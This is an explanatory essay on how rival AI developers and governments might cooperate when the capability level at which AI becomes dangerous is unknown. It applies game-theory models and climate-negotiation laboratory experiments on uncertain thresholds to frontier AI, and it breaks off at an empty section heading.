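# Cooperation against AI risks whose danger threshold is unknown

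## What cooperating against an unknown danger threshold means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems, and the companies and the two governments expect to benefit from building better ones. Many of the people involved also believe that AI above some level of capability could cause a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including its builders. If they are right, the rivals share an interest in stopping short of that level, or at least in not reaching it before they know how to handle it. But nobody knows what that level is. Research on this problem draws on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on experiments that economists designed with climate change in mind.

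The potential gains from AI are large enough to explain why no party wants to hold back alone. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The same essay lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks. States also stand to gain from being first. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, includes military advantage and influence over technical standards among these gains. Mistrust adds to this reluctance. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had ruled out a moratorium because the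 country would lose its edge over China. Chinese experts in the same article saw American calls to slow down as a way of containing China.

### Two games that look alike

Abraham and colleagues model the race as a game in which two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, how to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can stand in for people at most mental work). Each can proceed at a baseline speed or accelerate and neglect risk. The first to develop AGI receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same speed, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents the catastrophe.

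Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. With a small catastrophe cost, c = 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with country 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better if all cooperated. If country 2 keeps to the baseline, country 1 gets 7 by accelerating and only 6 by holding back. If country 2 accelerates, country 1 gets 5 by accelerating too and only 3 by holding back. Country 2 faces the same payoffs, so both accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, since either country would gain by breaking the promise. Mutual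 acceleration is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Now raise c to 4 and leave everything else as it was.

| | Country 2 keeps to baseline | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps to baseline** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The countries are now in a coordination game, in which each party wants to cooperate if it expects the others to. If its rival holds back, a country that accelerates lowers its own payoff from 6 to 4, so mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium too, because a country that holds back alone suffers the catastrophe and will probably lose the race as well. The usual illustration is a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone.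 A commentary in Fortune (2026) applied it to the United States and China.

The two tables differ in whether c exceeds the gain from accelerating alone, which in this model equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 2 with the values above. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post of August 2026, makes a similar argument with a probability in place of the fixed c. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, W the gain from winning safely and D the loss in a disaster. Building while the other side pauses is worth (1 − q)W − qD, and pausing together is worth zero, so mutual restraint becomes stable once q exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, q must exceed 10 percent.

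Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each state. They may be right, but nobody has measured the quantities that would settle the question, and the two governments may not agree on them. If one government puts c at 1 and the other puts it at 4, the one with the lower figure accelerates regardless of what its rival does, and the rival, expecting this, does best to accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries have the same beliefs, which they list as a limitation of their model.

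Even when both sides see a coordination game, each still has to be confident that the other will cooperate. A focal point can help. This is an option that parties converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious. For example, people who must share a burden and cannot talk at length tend to split it equally, because an equal split needs no explanation.

### What a threshold adds

In both tables, accelerating is enough to cause the catastrophe, no matter how far development goes. Climate research offers a way to make the catastrophe depend on how far it goes. It starts from the idea of a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it, such as a cut in greenhouse gas emissions. In the model from *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), each unit of emission cuts costs the country that makes it more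 than that country gains, but less than all countries gain together. With only these assumptions, the model is a prisoner's dilemma in which no country cuts emissions.

With a threshold, every country suffers a large extra loss if total cuts fall short of a certain amount. A country that sees the others doing their part then has a selfish reason to do its own, because its shortfall would bring the loss on itself. For suitable costs there are two equilibria, one in which nobody cuts and one in which the group cuts just enough to avoid the loss, and all countries prefer the second. Fear of the loss deters countries from cheating, so a treaty doesn't have to punish those that do.

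When Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in the laboratory, groups that knew where the threshold lay mostly stayed on the safe side of it, even if they did not know how large the loss would be. When the location was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Near a known threshold, one party that contributes too little can push the whole group past it. When the threshold is uncertain, contributing less raises the risk only slightly, and the party is certain to keep what it did not contribute.

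In frontier AI, the contribution is restraint or safety work, and the public good is the absence of a catastrophe, which benefits developers that raced as well as those that held back.

### The danger threshold and the agreed line

In debates about AI, "threshold" can mean either the danger threshold or an agreed line. The danger threshold is the level of capability at which catastrophe becomes likely. Summits and company policies don't determine where it is. An agreed line is a limit that people choose and announce, and it may not match the danger threshold.

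Climate diplomacy shows how easily people mistake an agreed limit for a danger threshold. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 cited a scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, point out that no such scientific view exists, because researchers agree that there are dangerous thresholds but dispute where they are. Within a year of Copenhagen, negotiators were discussing 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement later included both figures. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that governments wanted the number to come from science because a limit picked by politicians would not have been credible as a point of no return.

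An agreed line can therefore fail even if everyone respects it, because it may lie beyond the danger threshold. It also lacks what made the known threshold so effective in the climate games, since a party that oversteps an agreed line slightly suffers nothing unless somebody notices and responds. The line can still show each party where the others intend to stop, which helps a good deal in a coordination game but much less in a prisoner's dilemma.

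Safety work might move the danger threshold, although nobody can move it just by announcing a new one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build a related idea into a model of two competing firms. In the model, a "safety threshold" rises at a steady speed as safety research and institutions improve, and there is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below it.

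Above the danger threshold, disaster becomes possible but is not immediate. Its hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. A constant hazard rate of 5 percent a year would mean about a 40 percent chance of disaster within ten years. In the model, the rate never falls as development gets further ahead of safety, and a firm that pauses above the threshold remains exposed until safety catches up. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding development back so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms always know exactly where safety stands. Real developers don't know this, which causes much of the difficulty.

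### Three things nobody knows

Threshold uncertainty means not knowing where the danger threshold lies, and it is the kind of uncertainty that undermined cooperation in the climate experiments. For AI, it includes doubt about which scale to measure the threshold on. Climate scientists can express a threshold in degrees or in parts per million of carbon dioxide, but AI "capability" might mean skill at biology, at breaking into computers, at deceiving an overseer, or some combination.

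It is also uncertain how close present models are to the threshold, and knowing the threshold would not help without knowing that. Barrett and Dannenberg mention sea fisheries, where both problems occur. Many species crash if their population falls below a certain minimum, but nobody knows that minimum or can count the fish. Catches may stay high until shortly before the crash because some species crowd together as their numbers fall. In AI, part of the uncertainty about how close models are to the threshold is deliberate, since companies hold unreleased models that rivals cannot see. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts that when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving in late 2026, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

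If AI development speeds up, a developer's distance from the danger threshold is also a poor guide to how long it will take to get there. Development could speed up through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human help and each generation can speed up work on the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treated full recursive self-improvement as still in the future and called it "not inevitable". By September 2026, Amodei had written that the process was starting to happen across the industry, while Salvaggio regards it as a speculative concept tied to the promises of an investment boom. If it does happen, a developer could be well short of the danger threshold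 at one evaluation and past it by the next.

Impact uncertainty means not knowing how large the loss is once the danger threshold is crossed. The losses people fear from AI differ widely in size. Amodei worries about a swarm of AI agents that could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the climate experiments, impact uncertainty did little harm to cooperation, but the players knew that even the smallest possible loss was worth avoiding. Governments that disagree about whether the loss would be large at all face the same mismatch as in the tables above, where one side sees a prisoner's dilemma and the other a coordination game.

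### What the proposed remedies would make certain

Most proposals for restoring coordination work by making something certain, though often not the danger threshold. A red line, for example, is an agreement to ban an AI capability, behaviour or use outright. It is meant to make certain what every party will refrain from, and a short, plain prohibition has a fair chance of becoming a focal point.

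A compute threshold is an agreed line based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers can count these calculations and estimate them before training starts, so a compute threshold can make it certain which models a rule covers, but it indicates only indirectly what those models can do. A capability threshold is an agreed line based on what a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It is meant to make it certain when a developer must add safeguards or stop. It is closer to the danger people care about, but somebody has to establish whether a given model has crossed it.

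Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in order to inform a decision about it, are meant to answer that question. If rival developers and governments accept the same tests and see the same results, they can at least agree on what present models can do. Abraham and colleagues argue that a shared interest in restraint will not lead to restraint unless both countries have common knowledge of the risks (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on) and some way to verify what the other is doing. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access much like an employee's. These evaluators could report on a model's abilities and give more assurance that a company is keeping its promises, which a test result alone cannot show.

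Early warnings bear most directly on threshold uncertainty. An early-warning indicator is a measurement or event that people take as a sign that the danger threshold is near. For the climate, Hurlstone and colleagues mention strong feedbacks within the climate system and statistical signs that the system is losing its ability to recover. A good indicator would narrow the range in which the danger threshold could lie, perhaps enough to put restraint back in each party's interest. For that to work with AI, a sign must appear before the danger threshold is reached, and competitors who distrust each other must interpret it the same way.

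## Theory: how much threshold uncertainty cooperation can survive

Narrowing the range in which a threshold could lie restores cooperation only if the range becomes narrow enough, and how narrow depends on what each party would lose in a catastrophe and what it saves by contributing less. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) derives this relationship for countries deciding how far to cut their emissions. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) uses a simpler version with poker chips and small sums of money, so the arithmetic is easy to check by hand.

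### The game

The game has N players, ten in the laboratory version. Each can contribute up to ten cheap chips, at cA = €0.10 each, and up to ten costly chips, at cB = €1 each. The cheap chips represent ordinary emission cuts, and the costly ones represent removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip contributed pays b = €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group's total falls short of the threshold, every player loses X = €15. The players know only that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between two totals, Qmin and Qmax.

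Without the threshold, nobody would have a reason to buy costly chips, because each costs €1 and returns only €0.50 to the whole group. A cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns €0.50 to the group, but its buyer gets back only €0.05, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma over the cheap chips. The threshold gives players a reason to buy costly chips, because the group has at most 100 cheap chips and Qmin is never below 100.

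### The dividing line

Suppose the group has agreed to contribute Qmax in total, which rules out the loss, and one player considers withholding a single costly chip. The player saves cB and forgoes b, for a gain of cB − b, or €0.95. The total is now one chip short of Qmax. The chance that the threshold lies in that gap is 1/(Qmax − Qmin), so the player's expected loss rises by X/(Qmax − Qmin). Contributing the chip is worthwhile if this added loss is at least as large as the saving, which gives the condition

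X ≥ (cB − b)(Qmax − Qmin).

The comparison is the same for the second and third chips, because every total in the range is equally likely to be the threshold. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium as long as the range is no wider than X/(cB − b). With the numbers above, this maximum width is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

The table applies this to Barrett and Dannenberg's four ranges, all centred on 150. Each row shows what happens when one player withholds one costly chip from a group that would otherwise contribute Qmax.

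| Range of the threshold | Player's saving | Player's added expected loss | Net result for the player | Net result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145–155 | €0.95 | €1.50 | −€0.55 | −€14.50 |
| 140–160 | €0.95 | €0.75 | +€0.20 | −€7.00 |
| 135–165 | €0.95 | €0.50 | +€0.45 | −€4.50 |
| 100–200 | €0.95 | €0.15 | +€0.80 | −€1.00 |

Withholding a chip doesn't pay when the range is 145–155, but it does when the range is 140–160, and cooperation then collapses. A player whose share is 16 chips gains €1.20 by withholding the six costly ones. Everyone else has the same incentive, and once all ten players act on it, the total drops to 100 cheap chips, which is below Qmin, so the loss is certain. The cheap chips then no longer protect anyone, and each costs its buyer five cents more than it returns, so the players withhold those too.

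A large reduction in uncertainty can therefore fail to increase cooperation. Shrinking the range from 100 chips to 20 leaves the equilibrium at zero, but shrinking it from 20 to 10 makes full cooperation possible. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation also broke down between the 10-chip and 20-chip ranges.

If the players know the threshold exactly, a single missing chip triggers the whole loss, so a player who is going to contribute less than their share might as well contribute nothing. With a threshold of 150 chips and a share of 15, contributing nothing saves the player €5.25, so any loss above €5.25 is enough to make the full share worth contributing. This follows from a condition in Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier paper, and a loss of €15 easily meets it.

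Even a known threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation. Barrett gives an example with 20 countries in which each further emission cut costs more than the last. As a group, the countries would want to avoid the catastrophe if it cost each of them at least 50 units, but avoiding it is an equilibrium only if the catastrophe would cost each of them at least 420.5. Between those figures, they are in a prisoner's dilemma even with no uncertainty. The gap arises because emission cuts also bring the small benefit b, which a self-interested country counts once and the group counts 20 times.

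### Why the group would still want to contribute

A player who withholds a chip keeps the whole saving but bears only a tenth of the added risk. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012), a lecture that uses the same game in pounds, works through the widest range, 100–200. If all ten players contribute 20 chips, each ends up with £30. If one player contributes 19 instead, that player's expected payoff rises to £30.80, each of the others' falls to £29.80, and the group's total falls from £300 to £299.

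Eliminating the risk is worthwhile for the group as long as the combined loss, NX, is at least (cB − bN) times the number of costly chips needed to reach Qmax. The combined loss is €150 and each costly chip has a net cost to the group of €0.50, so the group could justify contributing up to 300 of them on top of its 100 cheap ones, and the condition holds for any Qmax up to 400. The players have only 200 chips between them, so in every version of the game they would do best together by contributing Qmax.

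A wider range of possible thresholds therefore raises the amount the players should contribute together, even as it reduces what each will contribute alone. A group that knows the threshold is 150 needs 150 chips, but a group that knows only that it lies between 100 and 200 needs 200 to be safe. Barrett observes that countries can end up acting as if the risk did not exist even when it is very great.

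Contributing nothing remains an equilibrium in every version. If nobody else contributes, a player's own 20 chips cannot bring the total up to Qmin, so buying them would waste money. Below the dividing line, the players only have to coordinate on the better equilibrium. Above it, no better equilibrium exists, so they would need some other means of enforcement, such as a treaty with penalties.

### Why uncertainty about the loss does less harm

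Now suppose the players know the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. A chip that reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth one percent of the average loss, which is still €15. The condition for cooperation therefore doesn't change, and neither does the dividing line if the threshold is uncertain as well. In this example, even the smallest possible loss, €10, is well above the €5.25 a player could save by contributing nothing.

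Threshold uncertainty works differently because it spreads the same expected loss over more chips. If the range of possible thresholds doubles, each chip does half as much to prevent the catastrophe, but its price stays the same.

The argument assumes that players are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff. It also assumes that the average loss is finite. This isn't true for some distributions with fat tails, in which extreme outcomes are relatively likely.

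### Uneven distributions

Nobody would expect a real threshold to be equally likely everywhere within a range and impossible just outside it. For other distributions, the decision to contribute depends on the probability density at the margin, which here is the chance that the next chip is the one that reaches the threshold. A costly chip is worth contributing if X times this density is at least cB − b. With the numbers above, the density must be at least 0.95/15, or about 6.3 percent per chip. The 145–155 range meets this condition, at 10 percent, but the 140–160 range does not, at 5 percent. In Barrett's original model, a country likewise keeps cutting emissions until the cost of the next unit equals b plus X times the density.

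Suppose the threshold follows a bell curve centred on 150 chips with a standard deviation of 5. The density is about 8 percent per chip at the centre and falls below 6.3 percent at a total of about 153. Self-interested players can sustain contributions only up to that point, which leaves roughly a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. The group would do best to continue to about 163, where the chance is below one percent. If the standard deviation is 10 chips, the density never exceeds 4 percent, so nobody contributes.

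An even distribution is unusually favourable to cooperation. Its density stays constant up to Qmax, so players who find the first costly chip within the range worthwhile also find the last one worthwhile, and the risk disappears. With a bell curve, individuals have least reason to take the final steps towards safety. Fatter tails change little in Barrett's analysis, since the density there is still low. Barrett jokingly suggests that the world could solve its collective action problem by building a machine that would set off a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases, putting all the probability at a single point.

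More uncertainty can occasionally increase contributions. McBride's *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (2004) models players who either contribute or do not. Each contributes if the chance of being pivotal, meaning of deciding the outcome, is at least the cost of contributing divided by the value of success. When success is valuable enough, total contributions reach far into the upper tail of the threshold's distribution, where a wider distribution has more probability. The chip game can show the same effect. If the loss is €150 instead of €15, players contribute about 161 chips under the narrower bell curve and about 169 under the wider one. The remaining chance of catastrophe still rises, from about 1 percent to almost 3 percent, because the extra chips don't make up for all the extra uncertainty. McBride's experiment supported the theory only moderately.

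### Players who disagree about the threshold

So far all the players have shared beliefs about where the threshold might be. If their beliefs differ, each player applies the condition using their own density. Suppose some of the ten players think the range is 145–155, the others think it is 140–160, and everyone knows who thinks what. Those who believe in the wider range contribute their cheap chips but no costly ones. The rest may be willing to make up the shortfall, because in their view each costly chip is still worth more than it costs. If four players believe in the wider range, the other six can reach 155 by contributing about 19 chips each.

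With five doubters, the group can reach at most 150 chips. The believers then see an even chance of catastrophe even though they are contributing everything they have. A believer who withholds all ten costly chips saves €9.50 and adds only €7.50 of expected loss, so the arrangement collapses. A group can therefore cooperate despite a minority that disagrees, provided the others can contribute enough extra and one player's extra contribution can make up for another's shortfall. That second condition may fail for AI, where the danger could depend on the single most capable system.

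The players may have no agreed distribution, which economists call ambiguity. Theorists differ on its effect. In the model from *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022), ambiguity makes players more pessimistic about the chance of a total loss, so they contribute more, but the accompanying experiment found no effect. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which ambiguity made threshold uncertainty particularly damaging. The density condition suggests why pessimism could either raise or lower contributions. A player has a strong reason to contribute if they fear that the threshold is just beyond the present total, but no reason if they fear that it is out of reach.

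In the model by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, who name AI among the problems with this structure, each player can pay to learn the threshold before deciding whether to contribute. They show that this information is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing, because an uninformed player could contribute every time and at worst waste that amount. The information can be worth more to the group, so individual parties have too little reason to pay for research that would benefit all of them. When buyers share what they learn, cooperation takes hold at lower levels of risk than when they keep it to themselves.

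### Carrying the formula to AI

Nobody has estimated the model's quantities for frontier AI, so applying the formula there only extrapolates from climate economics. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) provides some precedent by adapting a related game to cooperation on AI safety and ethics. In that version, the payoffs include the perceived chance of a bad outcome multiplied by its perceived size, which is similar to the expected loss here.

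One way to apply the theory to AI is to measure restraint in months of development forgone. Suppose developers think the danger threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within a window of a certain number of months of progress. Then cB − b is a developer's net gain from one more month of racing. Mutual restraint can be an equilibrium only if the window, in months, is no wider than a developer's loss from catastrophe divided by this monthly gain. For example, if the loss equals the gain from 20 months of racing, the window can be no wider than 20 months.

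If the loss includes human extinction, X could be enormous compared with any commercial or military gain, and by this formula cooperation could survive very wide uncertainty. Barrett considered the extreme case for the climate, based on the economist Martin Weitzman's result that, on certain assumptions about risk and preferences, the expected loss from climate catastrophe is infinite. Barrett points out that every country would then want to do everything in its power to prevent the catastrophe whatever the others did, so coordination would be unnecessary. But the assumptions are hard to accept. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that they imply people put an infinite value on avoiding a small risk of death, and everyday behaviour contradicts this.

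A large X also affects behaviour only if the decision-maker believes in it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. As in Abraham and colleagues' two-country game, a large enough loss from catastrophe can make restraint serve each state's own interest, but the states' choices depend on the loss they perceive, which may differ from the true one. The case for cooperation in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly depends on the leading nations coming to understand that a race endangers the winner too. A government that thinks catastrophe unlikely at any level of capability will estimate a low expected loss, and its dividing line will be correspondingly narrow.

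The party must also count the loss as its own. A company's owners can lose no more money than the company is worth, however many other people a catastrophe harms. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses. If X in the formula is a company's market value, it may be thousands of times smaller than the harm to the public, and the dividing line falls in proportion.

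A large potential loss does less to sustain cooperation when restraint means giving up a lot. Doubling the net gain from each month of racing halves the width of uncertainty that cooperation can survive. This gain includes whatever a developer or state expects to get from being ahead of its rivals. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a larger advantage for the winner means that states will pause only if they expect a worse catastrophe. The people who expect the most from AI may therefore find restraint hard to justify even if they take the danger seriously.

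Mutual racing can remain an equilibrium too, however large the loss. In the chip game with a threshold between 145 and 155, a player who stands to lose a million euros can still buy only 20 chips, which achieves nothing if the other nine players buy none.

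## Laboratory experiments with uncertain thresholds

In theory, self-interested players contribute nothing once the threshold is uncertain enough. But people often cooperate more than self-interested players would, especially if they can communicate first, so economists have tested the prediction by having volunteers play the game for money.

For their 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. The students played the chip game from the previous section and heard nothing about climate change. Each had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that they could not spend, so nobody could end up owing money. Ten groups played each of four versions. The threshold was either 150 chips or equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the loss was either €15 or anywhere from €10 to €20.

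Before buying chips, every player proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution of their own. Everyone saw these figures and knew that nobody had to honour them. After the players had contributed, a volunteer spun a computerised wheel to settle whatever was still uncertain.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss, including all ten that didn't know how large it would be. The other two failed because one player in each gave far less than they had pledged. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four faced at least an 80 percent chance of it, and all four suffered it after the wheel was spun.

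Contrary to the prediction, most players contributed something. When only the threshold was uncertain, 30 percent gave nothing, but 36 percent gave exactly ten chips, the full number of cheap ones.

### Proposals, pledges and contributions

The groups that failed had set higher targets than the groups that succeeded. The table shows averages in chips, with individual pledges multiplied by ten to give a group total.

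| What was uncertain | Proposed for the group | Pledged by the group | Contributed by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 |
| The loss | 149 | 144 | 156 |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 |

Eighty-two percent of the players in the third row gave less than they had pledged. If they had all kept their pledges, an average group would have had a 58 percent chance of avoiding the loss.

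The players used their proposals differently when the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold and a known loss, 83 percent proposed exactly 150 chips, and more than half then contributed exactly 15, an equal share. With an uncertain threshold, the group would have done best to contribute 200, but only 29 percent proposed that. In a questionnaire after the game, players said they had chosen their proposals to get others to contribute and thought a figure below 200 would be more believable.

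The result most relevant to AI is that players facing an uncertain threshold named a common target, but naming it was not enough to make them meet it. A limit agreed among AI developers could fail in the same way if the danger threshold remains very uncertain. Students who knew the threshold also made non-binding pledges, but 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged. They trusted each other more because they could see that everyone had a strong reason to keep their word.

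Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that treaties have to supply such a reason in another way. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that do not take part. If losing this trade costs a country more than it saves by staying out, it will want to join as long as the others do, so joining becomes a coordination game.

### How narrow the range has to be

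Barrett and Dannenberg published the follow-up experiment in 2014. It involved 500 students and five ranges for the threshold. The dividing line of 15.8 chips falls between the second and third rows of the table.

| Range of the threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
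| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the two papers probably share those groups. The three rows between them are new evidence and fit the theory well. Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 turned partial success into complete failure. Pledge-keeping declined more gradually and was already lower at 145–155, where every player still had a selfish reason to cooperate if the others did.

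Different payoffs would move the break, and it did not appear in a later experiment. Researchers in Vienna ran a close variant of the ten-player game, in which six of ten groups reached a known threshold of 150. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the average chance of reaching it was 50 percent, not significantly lower than with the known threshold. With a range of 140–160, it was 74 percent. Unlike the Magdeburg students, the Vienna players mostly kept their pledges even under uncertainty.

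One possible explanation is that the Magdeburg students had played five practice rounds with changing groups and may have learned not to rely on other people's pledges. The Vienna players had no such experience. If so, threshold uncertainty tempts people to break their promises, but they may not do it until they have seen others break theirs. Rival AI developers have watched each other for years, so they may be more like the Magdeburg students.

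The Vienna researchers also tested a version in which every player had to reach the threshold individually. This is closer to a world in which a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe. When players knew that each of them had to give 15 chips, nine of ten groups succeeded. When the requirement could be anywhere from 10 to 20 chips, the average chance of success fell to 15 percent, even though cooperation was still an equilibrium in theory. About one player in six gave fewer than 15 chips, and the others could not make up the shortfall.

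### When nobody knows the odds

The players in these experiments knew that every threshold within the range was equally likely. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) tested what happens without that knowledge. Their 180 students played ten rounds in groups of six. Each started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each round. If the fund ended below the threshold, all six players lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

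Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another ten knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240. For the last ten groups, the experimenters, without explaining why, asked a student in another room to distribute 52 balls among the same 13 values however they liked. A ball drawn at random after the game determined the threshold. Until then, neither the players nor the experimenters knew how likely each value was.

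Groups paid an average of €121 when they knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds, and €83 when they knew neither. Their first proposals averaged between €122 and €124 in all three versions. Every group that knew the threshold reached €120, compared with two of the ten that knew only the odds and none of those that knew neither.

The drop from €121 to €101 is less of a failure than it seems. Players in this game who have paid a lot into the fund have less money left to protect, so the best total for a group that knew only the odds was about €100. Self-interested players would have paid €40 at most. The further drop to €83 is harder to justify, but with so few groups it may be partly due to chance. When Dannenberg and colleagues controlled for the groups' first proposals and first-round payments, the remaining difference between known and unknown odds was not statistically significant.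 *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* found no effect of ambiguity. The evidence that ambiguity harms cooperation is therefore weaker than the evidence on threshold uncertainty in general.

A group's first-round payments predicted its later payments better than its first proposals did. Among groups that did not know the odds, the correlation with later payments was 0.78 for first-round payments and 0.24, which was not statistically significant, for first proposals. The group that paid least overall (€26) paid €6 in the first round, and the group that paid most (€118) paid €14. Of the players who did not know the odds, 40 percent said that they had paid less than they planned because others paid little, compared with 3 percent of those who knew the threshold.

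Generous people would pay more in every round anyway, so the correlation does not prove that early payments encourage later ones. But the players' explanations suggest that early payments do have this effect. For an AI developer, the equivalent of an early payment would be a sacrifice that rivals can see, such as postponing a training run.

### Warnings that arrive during the game

In the 2014 chip game, each group faced the same range throughout. A real early warning would reach people who have already faced greater uncertainty and may have stopped cooperating. Hurlstone and colleagues (2025) tested this situation with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, using nearly the same game as Dannenberg and colleagues. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned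 that the range had narrowed to within either 30 or 10 percent of $120. All groups then made new proposals and pledges.

| What groups knew about the threshold | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 exactly | $119 | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The more precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. It also appeared to raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 42 to 61 percent, but with ten groups in each version, the difference was not statistically significant. The less precise warning had no reliable effect on either measure. Groups that received it paid slightly more but were no safer, because the new range ruled out the low thresholds they might have reached. A total of $101 gives a 42 percent chance of success if the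 threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, but only about 24 percent if it lies between $84 and $156.

Even after the precise warning, most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of catastrophe. Paying $132 would have eliminated the risk and cost each player only $2 more, but just two of the ten groups did so.

A warning can also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* with 750 people in groups of five, who paid tokens into a similar fund. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was now between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. The fund then needed about 150 tokens instead of the expected 100.

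These groups paid much more after the warning, but only 28 percent of those given the less precise warning and 36 percent of those given the more precise one reached 150 tokens. Of the groups that had faced a threshold between 100 and 200 from the start, 28 percent reached 150 without any warning, so the warnings made no significant difference. Timing was part of the difficulty, because a group could pay at most 100 tokens in the second half of the game. A group that had paid 50 by then could reach 150 only if every player paid the maximum in every remaining round.

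The experiment also showed that groups may fail to reach a known threshold when doing so takes most of their money. All groups reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, which took half of their money, but only 64 percent reached one of 150, which took three quarters. At the lower threshold, uncertainty did not significantly reduce payments, perhaps because the range was narrower than in earlier repeated games. If restraint in AI means giving up most of the expected benefits, some people might not stop even if they knew where the danger threshold was.

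Pledges that groups made after the midpoint predicted their total payments much better than their original pledges did. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest requiring countries to submit new commitments when a warning arrives, and the same requirement could apply to AI developers.

Experiencing some of the damage may not help for long either. *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (Max Planck Society, 2026) describes an experiment led by the biologist Manfred Milinski in which simulated climate disasters raised contributions only temporarily and did not improve groups' overall success.

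### An experiment framed as an AI race

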